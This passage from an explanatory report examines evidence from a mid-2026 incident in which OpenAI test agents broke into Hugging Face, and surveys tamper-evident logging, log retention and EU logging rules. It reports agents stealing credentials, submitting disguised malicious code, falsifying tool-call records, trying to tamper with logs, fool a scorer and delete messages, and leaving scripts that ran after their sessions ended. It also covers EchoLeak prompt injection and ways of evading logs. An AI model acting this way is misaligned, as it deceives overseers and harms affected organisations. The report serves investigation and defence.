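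Three other sampled messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. The last came from a background process that an agent had started much earlier, which posted a message whenever someone ran `tar`, a program for bundling files. The investigators found the tool call that started it. They think the agent was probably still running when the message appeared and that the end of its transcript is missing, but the container might instead have kept running after the agent stopped.

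In either case, the agent caused the message, although no tool call in its transcript has a matching time. An investigator who considered only agents active at that moment would have attributed the message to someone else. The same problem affects services such as Hugging Face, because a script an agent leaves behind can keep sending requests after the agent has finished.

Some agents deliberately left scripts that would post information about OpenAI's scoring program when it began to check their work, after the agents themselves had stopped. The investigators found 351 messages that might have come from such scripts, but they expect most to be false alarms. Agents often set off their own scripts by accident, and the text of a message didn't show whether the scoring program or the agent had triggered it.

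### Errors by the AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators couldn't read them all. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked selected parts by hand.

These analysts made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The analysts were also poor at distinguishing messages about tampering with logs from messages about tricking the scoring program, so the investigators combined the two categories.

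Errors of judgement were harder to catch. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

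The review also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that reviewed their behaviour. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed them. Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using a model from a different developer.

The mistakes affect some findings more than others. A person can check whether a message on the board matches the text of a tool call, and the estimated times agreed well with OpenAI's exact ones. Claims about how often agents acted for a particular reason depend much more on the analysts' judgement, which the investigators had little time to check.

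### What outsiders found in public

The agents also left traces that anyone could read, because they used public repositories on Hugging Face to send commands to the machines they had taken over and to collect the results. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, a study by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, is based on more than 500 files the agents left in public places like these.

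Other traces survived in a public dataset of information about Hugging Face's repositories, according to the LessWrong post *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* (2026). The dataset updates automatically and had copied some of the agents' payloads from the descriptions of repositories they had created. The researchers used it to recover a program for controlling machines remotely, the names of several accounts, and the locations where the agents had stored results. They also found exposed keys in public repositories and worked with Hugging Face to get them removed.

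A payload in a repository is evidence that someone put it there, but it may have failed, or the agent may have replaced it before any machine ran it. The LessWrong post describes repositories that contained both a program and text designed to start that program, and notes that the text might have started an earlier program instead. A file containing a command's output is better evidence, because it shows that some machine ran the command. But some of the results were encrypted, so outsiders couldn't always tell what the agents had obtained.

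The researchers had even less evidence about the agents themselves. They found two groups of accounts with different habits, but couldn't tell whether these belonged to separate agents or to different phases of the same attack. Because the agents had openly labelled their control programs as such, the researchers suggested that they might have taken the attack for an exercise, but warned that their conclusions about the agents' psychology were subjective. The transcripts suggest otherwise for at least some agents. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised attacks only on the test's target, not on Hugging Face.

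### What each set of records could establish

| Records | What they could establish alone | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs | which of its systems and data the intruders reached | who the intruders were |
| Logs from the Modal sandbox | many of the commands sent through it, and when | why the agents sent them, and what they did by other routes |
| The message board | what the agents told one another | whether it was true |
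| The transcripts | each agent's requests, results and reasoning | exact times, activity lost in resets, and what happened inside Hugging Face beyond the results returned |
| Public traces | what the agents had published, and some results | whether each payload ran, and which agent wrote it |

Working out the agents' motives required several of these records. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions and the datasets they opened that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts suggest that this was only part of the motive. Wijk and colleagues had an analyst label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it picked one main reason for each agent, about 60% fell into the first group and about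 30% into the second. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, but the labels fit the agents' earlier work on the board, most of which was about fooling the scoring program. Hugging Face's own logs showed what the agents had gained from the break-in more reliably than the transcripts could, and the company based its statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets on those logs.

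The number of agents was also hard to see from outside. Hugging Face's summary describes the intruder as "the agent", but the board and the transcripts showed that about 700 agents took part and divided the work among themselves.

A name can connect records that different groups published. The LessWrong post describes a file named `ourc817c_recon1_final.json.gz`, which contained results from Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues list OURC817C among the agents that signed messages on the board with a secret key. The matching names suggest that this agent, or one working with it, produced the file. Any agent could have used the name, so to confirm this, someone would need to check OURC817C's transcript for the command that created the file.

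Hugging Face's records can also correct an agent's account of events. On 13 July, the company cut off the intruders' access. Some agents understood from the error messages that their credentials no longer worked. Another agent also lost access to a system it was using, but assumed the service was under maintenance or overloaded and decided to wait. Someone reading only that agent's transcript might have made the same mistake.

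The accounts differ on how many credentials the agent found and posted. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, while Wijk and colleagues say that it quickly found two that worked and posted those. Both could be right if the agent found the others later or if the two counts cover different things. The copy of the board includes the text of the agent's messages, which should settle the question.

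Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that an AI analyst had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and none of the investigators could explain why. The number of actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction fell by half that day, so the stoppage may have limited the damage more than anything Hugging Face had done by then. Because the agents had not mentioned a shared deadline, Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down. If so, the evidence is probably in the logs of the OpenAI systems that started and stopped the agents, but the investigators couldn't search those logs directly.

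## Whether the records can be believed

OpenAI assured the outside investigators that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not have confirmed that there was none from the transcripts alone. The firm in the missing-folder example has the same difficulty, because its own transcript and the storage company's log both come from parties with an interest in the outcome, and the agent may have been able to influence one of the two records.

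An entry can fail an investigator in three ways:

- It was false when written. The agent deleted a folder at 14:05, but the transcript records that it listed one.
- It was true, but someone changed it later, perhaps by replacing the folder's path.
- Someone removed it.

These problems can all arise without dishonesty. A harness that cuts off a warning writes a false entry, and a container reset can delete true ones. The difference between false and deleted entries matters because the best-known technical safeguards detect only changes and removals, not entries that were false when written.

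### Hash chains

A log is *tamper-evident* if anyone who checks it can detect later changes. The simplest way to build one is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash covers the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data, then

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The first entry uses a fixed starting value for $h_0$. The table shows a chain for the four calls that changed something or sent a message. The hashes are invented and have four digits instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 hash.

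| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 copy `/reports/2018` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03 copy `/reports/2019` | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 14:05 delete `/reports/2019` | b204 | 59fa |
| 4 | 14:06 email the employee | 59fa | e83d |

Suppose someone changes the path in entry 3 to `/reports/drafts`. The entry's hash changes, say to 0d47, but entry 4 still contains the original hash, 59fa, so a checking program reports a mismatch. If the person deletes entry 3 instead, entry 4 still contains 59fa but the entry now before it has the hash b204, which reveals the gap.

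Deleting both entries 3 and 4 leaves no mismatch, because the remaining two entries form a valid chain. The log then looks as if the agent stopped at 14:03. An entry that was false when first written also passes the check. If entry 3 had said "list" from the start, its hash would match the false text.

Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 3 and recalculate the hashes of entries 3 and 4. Hash functions are public, and an ordinary laptop can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. *Event auditing system*, a patent on secure logging, makes this criticism of an earlier scheme that linked files by their hashes. An attacker has to alter the linked files as well, which is harder but still possible.

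### Lodging hashes with someone else

The usual remedy is *anchoring*, which means storing hashes where the person who controls the log can't change them. At 14:10, the firm might send e83d to an outside timestamping company, which signs the hash and the time together. Because each hash depends on all the earlier ones, e83d commits the firm to all four entries. If someone later rewrites or shortens the log, the remaining entries will no longer produce e83d. The timestamping company receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the folders.

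AWS offers something similar for CloudTrail. If the customer turns on integrity validation, AWS produces a signed file of hashes every hour, and each file includes the signature of the one before.

Anchoring doesn't protect entries written since the last lodged hash. If the firm lodges one every hour on the hour, an intruder who deletes a folder at 14:05 has until 15:00 to rewrite the entry recording the deletion. The firm can shorten this period by lodging hashes more often, but this means sending more requests to the outside company. Even a hash lodged at 14:10 would show only that the entry existed by then, not that the deletion happened at 14:05 or at all.

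### Forward-secure logs

An attacker sometimes takes control of the machine that keeps the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and prevents the attacker from reading entries written before the takeover, or from changing or destroying them without detection.

The protection against changes comes from replacing the secret key after every entry. The logging machine starts with a key $k_1$, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The logging machine uses $k_1$ to calculate an authentication code for entry 1, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then calculates the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

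$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so an attacker who finds $k_4$ can't work out $k_3$. The trusted machine can calculate every key from $k_1$ and check every code.

If an agent takes over the logging machine just after the deletion at 14:05, it finds only $k_4$. It can use that key to write a false entry 4. It could also erase entry 3, which records the deletion, but any replacement would fail the check. The valid part of the log would then end at 14:03, although the agent was still working, and an investigator would have good reason to ask why.

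If the agent takes over at 14:04, it holds $k_3$ and can record the deletion as anything it likes. The log should still contain some evidence of the break-in, because the steps that led to the takeover happened before the agent held $k_3$.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To connect entry 3 to a hash lodged a million entries later, an investigator needs the text of every entry in between. In a storage company's log, many of those entries may belong to other customers.

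Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a tree of hashes instead. The basic structure is a *Merkle tree*. Let $a_i$ be the hash of entry $i$ alone. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one value remains, called the *root*:

$$p = H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2) \qquad q = H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4) \qquad r = H(p \,\|\, q)$$

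To prove that the delete entry is in the log, the storage company gives the firm the entry, along with $a_4$ and $p$. The firm calculates $a_3$ from the entry, then $q$, then $r$, and compares $r$ with the root that the company published that day. If they match, the entry was in the log when the company published the root, and the firm has confirmed this without seeing any of the other entries.

This proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since $2^{20}$ is about 1.05 million, 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

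Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest, so auditors challenge it to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Their software could record more than 1,750 events a second and answer more than 8,000 audits a second, so speed was already a weak objection to such logs in 2009. Organising the audits is harder. If nobody asks for proofs, a dishonest organisation can drop entries unnoticed, and if customers never compare the roots they receive, it can show each of them a different log.

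The presentation of the paper also lists an assumption that Crosby and Wallach make, which is that the clients, the programs that submit events to the log, can be trusted. An investigator who doubts an agent's transcript cannot assume this, because the doubt is about whether the program that reported the agent's actions can be trusted.

### Signed receipts from the service

The storage company could also sign its response to each request. A receipt for the 14:05 call might contain the request ID, the operation, the folder's internal ID, the outcome and the time. RFC 9421, the standard for signing HTTP requests, covers responses too, so the company wouldn't need a new format.

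If the service provider later changed its log, the log would no longer match the receipts it had signed. The firm running the agent couldn't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the provider's key. A receipt can also show that a transcript is false. For example, if the transcript records a listing and the receipt for the same request ID records a deletion, the transcript is wrong unless the provider made a mistake.

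The company has to manage signing keys and keep old public keys available for years. The firm has to store the receipts where the agent can't delete them. If the connection fails before the response arrives, the firm has no receipt for an action that may have taken effect. The signature only proves that the company made the statement, so a receipt for a deletion that later failed would still be valid.

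| Safeguard | False when written | Changed later | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | no help | detects it, unless someone recalculates the chain | detects gaps in the middle, not a missing end |
| Chain with lodged hashes | no help | detects it in entries covered by a lodged hash | the same |
| Forward-secure log | no help after a takeover | detects it in entries written before the takeover | usually detects it for the same entries |
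| Merkle tree with auditors | no help | detects it once auditors have a root | the same |
| Signed receipt | can expose a false transcript | can expose a change by either company | can expose a removal if the other company kept its copy |

### Falsified tool calls in the July 2026 transcripts

Entries that were false when written are the hardest to guard against. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July intrusion, or just over 7%. For these calls, the transcript shows one command but the agent had arranged for another to run. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately.

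Every case the investigators found was a small test like this, easy for a reader to spot. They looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, but found neither. They argue that concealed tampering is so different from these crude tests that, if agents had progressed to it, some intermediate cases should have turned up. Agents also had to prepare the falsification with steps that remained visible in their transcripts, which helped the investigators.

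That is a reasonable argument, but the search wasn't reliable enough to make it conclusive. It missed falsified calls by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96. The AI analysts also had trouble following background processes. An agent that falsified its record well would be the least likely to be counted.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. They weren't trying to deceive human investigators, but a false entry can still mislead them.

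The evidence on whether the records were changed later is weaker. In a summary of the findings, Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered some logs they could reach, but that the transcripts didn't come from those logs. Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, apparently without success. The investigators can't rule out that some of these attempts worked, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator powers over the machines running it.

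Some agents also tried to remove entries by causing a container reset. The investigators had seen no attempt succeed by 13 July, although a successful one might have erased the evidence that it happened.

If OpenAI had protected all 1,300 transcripts with a hash chain, the 96 falsified ones would still have passed the check. A hash chain detects only changes made after recording, and nobody changed "SPOOFTEST" after the harness recorded it.

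### The dispute over OpenAI's statement

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". A published criticism of the two reports calls this statement false, citing the 96 transcripts. The criticism adds that neither report can prove that the recorded commands were the ones the agents ran.

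OpenAI's statement can be true if "affected" means that an agent changed a stored log. Wijk and colleagues also saw no agent succeed in doing this. The statement could be true of the graders because OpenAI's version of the test had no model that read transcripts to check how the agent had found its answer.

The statement is much harder to defend if it means that the logs were accurate. Wijk and colleagues say that the falsified outputs appeared in the transcripts they received. They also guess that a grading model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these. A person or monitoring program reading the "SPOOFTEST" entry would have seen an output that the recorded command didn't produce.

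The critic is therefore right that the statement is less reassuring than it seems, but the 96 transcripts don't prove it false. OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means, and its monitors may read a different record made outside the agents' environment. OpenAI could settle this by saying whether its monitors read the same transcripts and, if not, whether their logs show the commands that actually ran.

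Hugging Face's logs independently confirm many requests that reached its systems, and the message board confirms that agents posted particular messages, so the complaint that nobody can verify the commands is also slightly overstated. The complaint seems justified, at least on the published evidence, for commands that stayed inside an agent's own environment, such as the "SPOOFTEST" one.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

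If an operator wants to rely on its records, a component that the agent can't reach should write them. Storing the transcript on a secure server isn't enough if its contents come from an environment that the agent can control. In July, the harness may have recorded exactly what it received and still produced a false transcript.

A gateway on a separate machine is a good place to record calls to third-party services. If the agent's transcript shows a request to list a folder but the agent's environment sends a delete request, the gateway receives the delete request and can log it. The gateway should sign its log entries with a key that the agent can't obtain. The operator should also store hashes of the entries outside its control, because its staff could otherwise rewrite the log undetected.

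A gateway that records the contents of requests has to decrypt them, so it becomes a store of confidential documents and an attractive target for attackers. It also misses any request that takes another route, as many did in July, and any command that runs only on the agent's machine. To record those commands, the operator needs a separate monitor beneath the agent's environment, which is harder to build and can still fail if the agent breaks out of that environment.

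The operator also has to decide what happens when the recorder stops working. If agents can carry on without it, an attacker can avoid being logged by crashing it, but if they have to stop, a minor fault can halt the firm's work. It may be best to block only actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, until the recorder works again.

### Comparing the record with the service's own log

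The operator should also compare its record with the log of the service that received the request. An agent would have to falsify both the firm's record and the storage company's log to hide the deletion. The comparison can expose all three failures, because a false, altered or missing entry in one usually won't match the other.

The operator has to check the transcript against the service's log to find calls that never reached the service, and the log against the transcript to find actions that the transcript doesn't contain. The second check would reveal a deletion disguised as a listing.

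Checking a small sample may not be enough. Suppose a run contains 1,000 calls, the agent has falsified five of them, and the operator compares a random 10% with the service's log. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is approximately

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

An operator that checks a tenth of the calls will usually miss a falsification. It would do better to check every deletion, payment and outgoing email automatically, and sample only the harmless calls.

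This check takes money and staff time. The operator may have to pay for detailed logs, save the service's request IDs, and write software that allows for retries and batches. Without that software, staff will get so many false alarms that they may start to ignore them. The check also can't verify purely local commands. Hugging Face's log couldn't have exposed the "SPOOFTEST" entry, because that command didn't involve Hugging Face.

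If a fact in both logs came from the harness, as the client's name did, their agreement is only weak evidence that the fact is correct. The storage company's record that it deleted a folder is much stronger evidence, because it comes from the company's own system.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that includes several of these safeguards. It is an individual Internet-Draft by a single author at CyberSecAI. The latest revision, 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but this is the author's aim and doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

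Each record in the format contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous record and may also be signed. A session should end with a record containing a hash that covers the earlier records, and the draft recommends storing this hash in a separate system. It also allows timestamps from an outside authority. Together, these features would reveal most later changes and removals, but only the basic hash chain is required.

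The draft does more to guard against false entries than an ordinary hash chain does. According to the draft, an agent's record of its own actions is weaker evidence because the agent could leave things out or alter them. Where an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, the draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. It does not require this, so an operator can let the agent write its own log and still follow the format.

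Another useful rule is that, for systems EU law classes as high-risk, the software must write one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another after it. If the agent's machine crashed during the 14:05 deletion, the earlier record would survive as evidence that the system had authorised it. In a record written before the action, though, "success" means only that the action was allowed to proceed.

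Several of the draft's choices would make an investigation harder. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses their hashes instead. The entry for the deletion would contain the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, but not the folder's path. An operator that wants the path has to keep it in a separate system. The hashes also protect privacy less than they seem to, because someone with a list of the firm's folders could hash the parameters for each folder and look for a match.

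The rules for erasing personal data create a more serious weakness. The operator replaces the erased record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the record's ID and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone's hash doesn't match the one stored in the next record, so the tombstone also contains the original hash, and checking software may then accept the break. Someone who wanted to hide the 14:05 deletion could replace its record with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. An investigator would know that a record had been removed, but couldn't tell from the chain whether the request was real. A signed authorisation for each erasure, stored outside the log, would help. Two programs that follow the draft could also disagree about the same log, because under the draft's general checking procedure, software flags every mismatch as tampering.

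If a session has no closing record, the draft treats the agent as having crashed and recommends that a monitoring system add the missing record. An intruder who deleted the last few records might therefore leave a log that appears to end in a crash. Lodging hashes during the session, as well as at its end, would make this much harder.

The draft also has no field for the request ID that a third-party service returns. Its entries for tool calls can name the tool and its server, but an investigator would still need a way to find the matching entry in the storage company's log. Operators can add the field themselves, because the draft tells software to preserve details it doesn't recognise.

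## How long records are kept and who may see them

The colleague in the missing-folder example notices the loss the next morning, when every relevant record still exists. But old reports can go unopened for a year. By then the storage company may have deleted its entry for 14:05 under its retention schedule, and a tamper-evident log can't restore an entry that its owner deleted legitimately.

### Standard retention periods

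Most services delete records after a fixed *retention period* unless the customer pays for a longer one or saves a copy. The table shows standard periods as of 2025. Ezell and colleagues found the Anthropic figures in May of that year.

| Record | Standard period | How a customer can keep it longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API inputs and outputs held to detect abuse | up to 30 days | save its own copy |
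| Anthropic: API inputs and outputs | 30 days, or up to two years if they broke its usage policies | save its own copy |
| CloudTrail: Event history | 90 days | have CloudTrail write to the customer's own storage |
| GitHub: audit log | 180 days, but 7 for Git operations | export the log or collect it continuously |
| Microsoft 365: standard audit log | 180 days | buy the premium service, which keeps the main records for a year |

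GitHub's seven-day limit applies to the entries for copying code out of a repository or sending changes into it. GitHub deletes these entries first, though they are often the most useful ones when a coding agent has misbehaved. CloudTrail's 90-day limit doesn't apply to data events, which go to storage the customer controls and stay there until the customer deletes them.

Companies also change how long they keep records. Microsoft extended its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days in October 2023, after the Exchange Online intrusion, but records from before the change still expired after 90 days. An investigator therefore needs to know which period applied when the service created the record.

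### The missing folder after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days

Suppose the office-software company keeps its audit log for 180 days and deleted files in a recycle bin for 93, as Microsoft's SharePoint does. The model's supplier keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days, and the firm has chosen to keep its own transcripts for 90. The table shows what remains after each period ends.

| Record | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
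|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's copy of the delete call | yes | no | no | no |
| Firm's transcript | yes | yes | no | no |
| Folder in the recycle bin, if the service put it there | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Office-software company's log entry | yes | yes | yes | no |

After 30 days, the firm can still explain the deletion, but it can no longer compare its transcript with the supplier's copy. If someone at the firm has edited the employee's instruction, the supplier can't help prove it.

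After 90 days, the log still shows that someone used the shared credential to delete the folder. The transcript is gone, so the firm probably can't tell which agent did it or why. The firm has three days left to restore the folder. After 180 days, all four records are gone, so a search that finds no deletion doesn't establish that none happened.

An investigator can match two records only while both exist, so the shorter retention period sets the limit. Here, the firm could extend the time for matching its transcript to the log from 90 days to 180 by changing one of its own settings. Keeping the transcript beyond 180 days would still help explain the agent's behaviour, but the firm would also need to save its own copy of the log entry to match the two.

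### Zero data retention

OpenAI and Anthropic offer some approved customers *zero data retention*, an agreement not to store inputs and outputs after processing them, with exceptions such as when the law requires storage. Under such an agreement, every entry in the first row of the table would be "no".

This leaves only the operator with a record of the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI doesn't store responses for these customers, so the harness has to send the earlier conversation with every request. The operator can therefore log everything the model received, but nobody can check that log against OpenAI's records.

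Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases. They suggest strict rules on who qualifies, which could at least reduce deliberate misuse. Such rules would help less with accidents, because an agent can also delete the wrong folder at a hospital or law firm that has good reasons for secrecy. A supplier could instead require these customers to keep their own transcripts for a minimum period, so that investigators would have records to examine even though the supplier kept none.

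### Two late disclosures

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If the portal kept its access logs for 30 days, the entries expired on 18 July, before OpenAI knew about the access. If it kept them for 90 days, the government had six days to find and save them.

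Those dates don't show whether the portal's staff had already noticed the access. If they hadn't, they would have had no reason to save the entries before hearing from OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

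An affected organisation needs its own logs to check what such a breach did. By 30 July, a breach in April was 91 to 120 days old, so an organisation that relied on CloudTrail's Event history could no longer look it up.

In both cases, the company that ran the agent had to tell others about events that were already months old. An affected organisation can check the company's account if it has kept its own records for that long. Otherwise, it has to accept the account.

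### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months. Three of its articles cover the subject:

- Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks, spot substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation.
- Article 19 requires *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep these logs for at least six months.
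- Article 26(6) requires the same of *deployers*, the organisations that use the system.

Both retention duties apply only to logs the company controls. Other EU or national laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a company that relied on a standard 180-day period would fall one to four days short.

The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second is AI used as a safety component in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July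 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

An agent that archives old reports would normally fall outside both groups, so the firm in the example would have no duty under these articles. If the agent ranked job applicants, the firm would have to keep the transcript, or whatever part of it served as the system's log. Even then, the Act would mainly help preserve the operator's records, because the storage company neither provides nor deploys the agent and so would have no duty under these articles to keep its own log.

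It would also have done little for the incidents of summer 2026, even with the original dates, because the Act excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to be isolated but reaches the internet is hard to classify under that rule, since nobody planned it as a real-world test.

Article 55 separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice. Article 55 itself requires only that reports be made "without undue delay". In September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, but would not say when the report had arrived.

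A reporting deadline can't prevent delays like the one in the Medicare case, because it runs only from when the company becomes aware of the incident. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) makes a related complaint, asking how the company failed to notice almost 20,000 hidden messages that its agents left on public websites over several weeks.

### What Ezell and colleagues propose to keep and share

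Ezell and colleagues' proposal covers three kinds of information and separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
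| System | the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, and links to public documentation | training information, and a record of changes to the model and harness |
| Tools | each tool's version, functions and access requirements | what the agent tried to do, what it received, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what a public summary leaves out. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make this AI assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices show that Copilot's filters let the instructions in and the data out, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as an attack and obeyed anyway. To find out, an outsider would need the email,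 the prompts, the model's reasoning, and a description of the filters before and after the fix. The answer matters because a filter that catches this email may do nothing about the underlying weakness.

Under the proposal, developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation became necessary. They would also keep logs for longer in risky settings, such as when an agent gives financial advice or can buy things through a user's account, even if nobody had reported a problem.

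This seems a sensible way to divide the burden, but the row on tools requires information that most operators don't have. The storage company knows the state of its folders before and after the call, but the operator usually doesn't. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that no secure system exists for sharing such records between organisations, that companies don't know what liability they take on by documenting an incident, and that the scheme is voluntary without regulation.

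### The privacy case against long retention

An agent's transcript can contain whatever the agent read. For the archiving job, this might include salaries, medical notes and complaints about named colleagues, none of which is needed to explain a deletion. Most runs never lead to a dispute, so nearly all of this information would go unused in storage. Meanwhile, someone could steal it, an employer could search it to monitor staff, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

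In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order remained in effect until September. It didn't cover customers with zero data retention agreements, which is one reason some companies want them.

EU data protection law also says that organisations should keep personal data no longer than they need it. "We might have an incident one day" is a weak reason for keeping everything indefinitely, and the benefit of extra time falls quickly. Suppose that incidents take 60 days on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery each day. The share discovered while a record still exists is then

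$$P(R) = 1 - e^{-R/60}$$

where $R$ is the retention period in days. That gives 11% for 7 days, 39% for 30, 78% for 90 and 95% for 180. Going from 180 days to 360 would double the amount of personal data in storage and raise the share by less than five percentage points. The 60 days are an assumption, but the same pattern appears with any average.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection, at least for an ordinary firm. In the earlier example, 10,000 runs a day took up about 4 GB a day with each turn stored once. Keeping 180 days of these records takes about 720 GB, which would cost less than $20 a month at S3's standard price in 2025.

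Redaction, one of three common replies to the privacy objection, removes names and other personal details before storage. It works well for fields with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but badly for free text. A program that removes personal details might also remove the folder's name or the planted instruction that caused the deletion. Redaction also doesn't always satisfy the people concerned. In the same copyright case, the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and OpenAI objected that this still invaded its users' privacy.

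Another response is to give access in stages. An investigator might first see only the times, tool names and request IDs. If these pointed to one run, a second person could approve access to that run's text, and the system would log who opened it. This protects people from casual searches by staff, but it gives less protection against a thief or a court order because the full text still exists.

The third is to delete by default and hold data only after an incident. This protects privacy best, and it works when somebody notices a missing folder the next morning. It fails when an incident is discovered late. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access at least 44 days after it happened, so a hold placed on the day it learned couldn't have saved an entry that was kept for only 30 days.

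A better compromise is to keep some parts of the record longer than others. The firm could keep the time, tool, object ID, request ID and outcome of every call for a year, and the full text for 30 to 90 days unless someone places a hold on it. Once the full text is gone, the remaining record would still show which run deleted the folder, but often not why. The firm would accept that loss to protect its employees' privacy.

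### The terms of access at OpenAI

The July intrusion is the best-documented case of outsiders getting access to a developer's records. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and first spent two days in its offices. After they raised problems with the data in earlier versions of their report, OpenAI invited them back for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August.

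OpenAI set the dates for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later. Six of the seven questions in the agreement concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

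The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the agents to see how they behaved under slightly different conditions.

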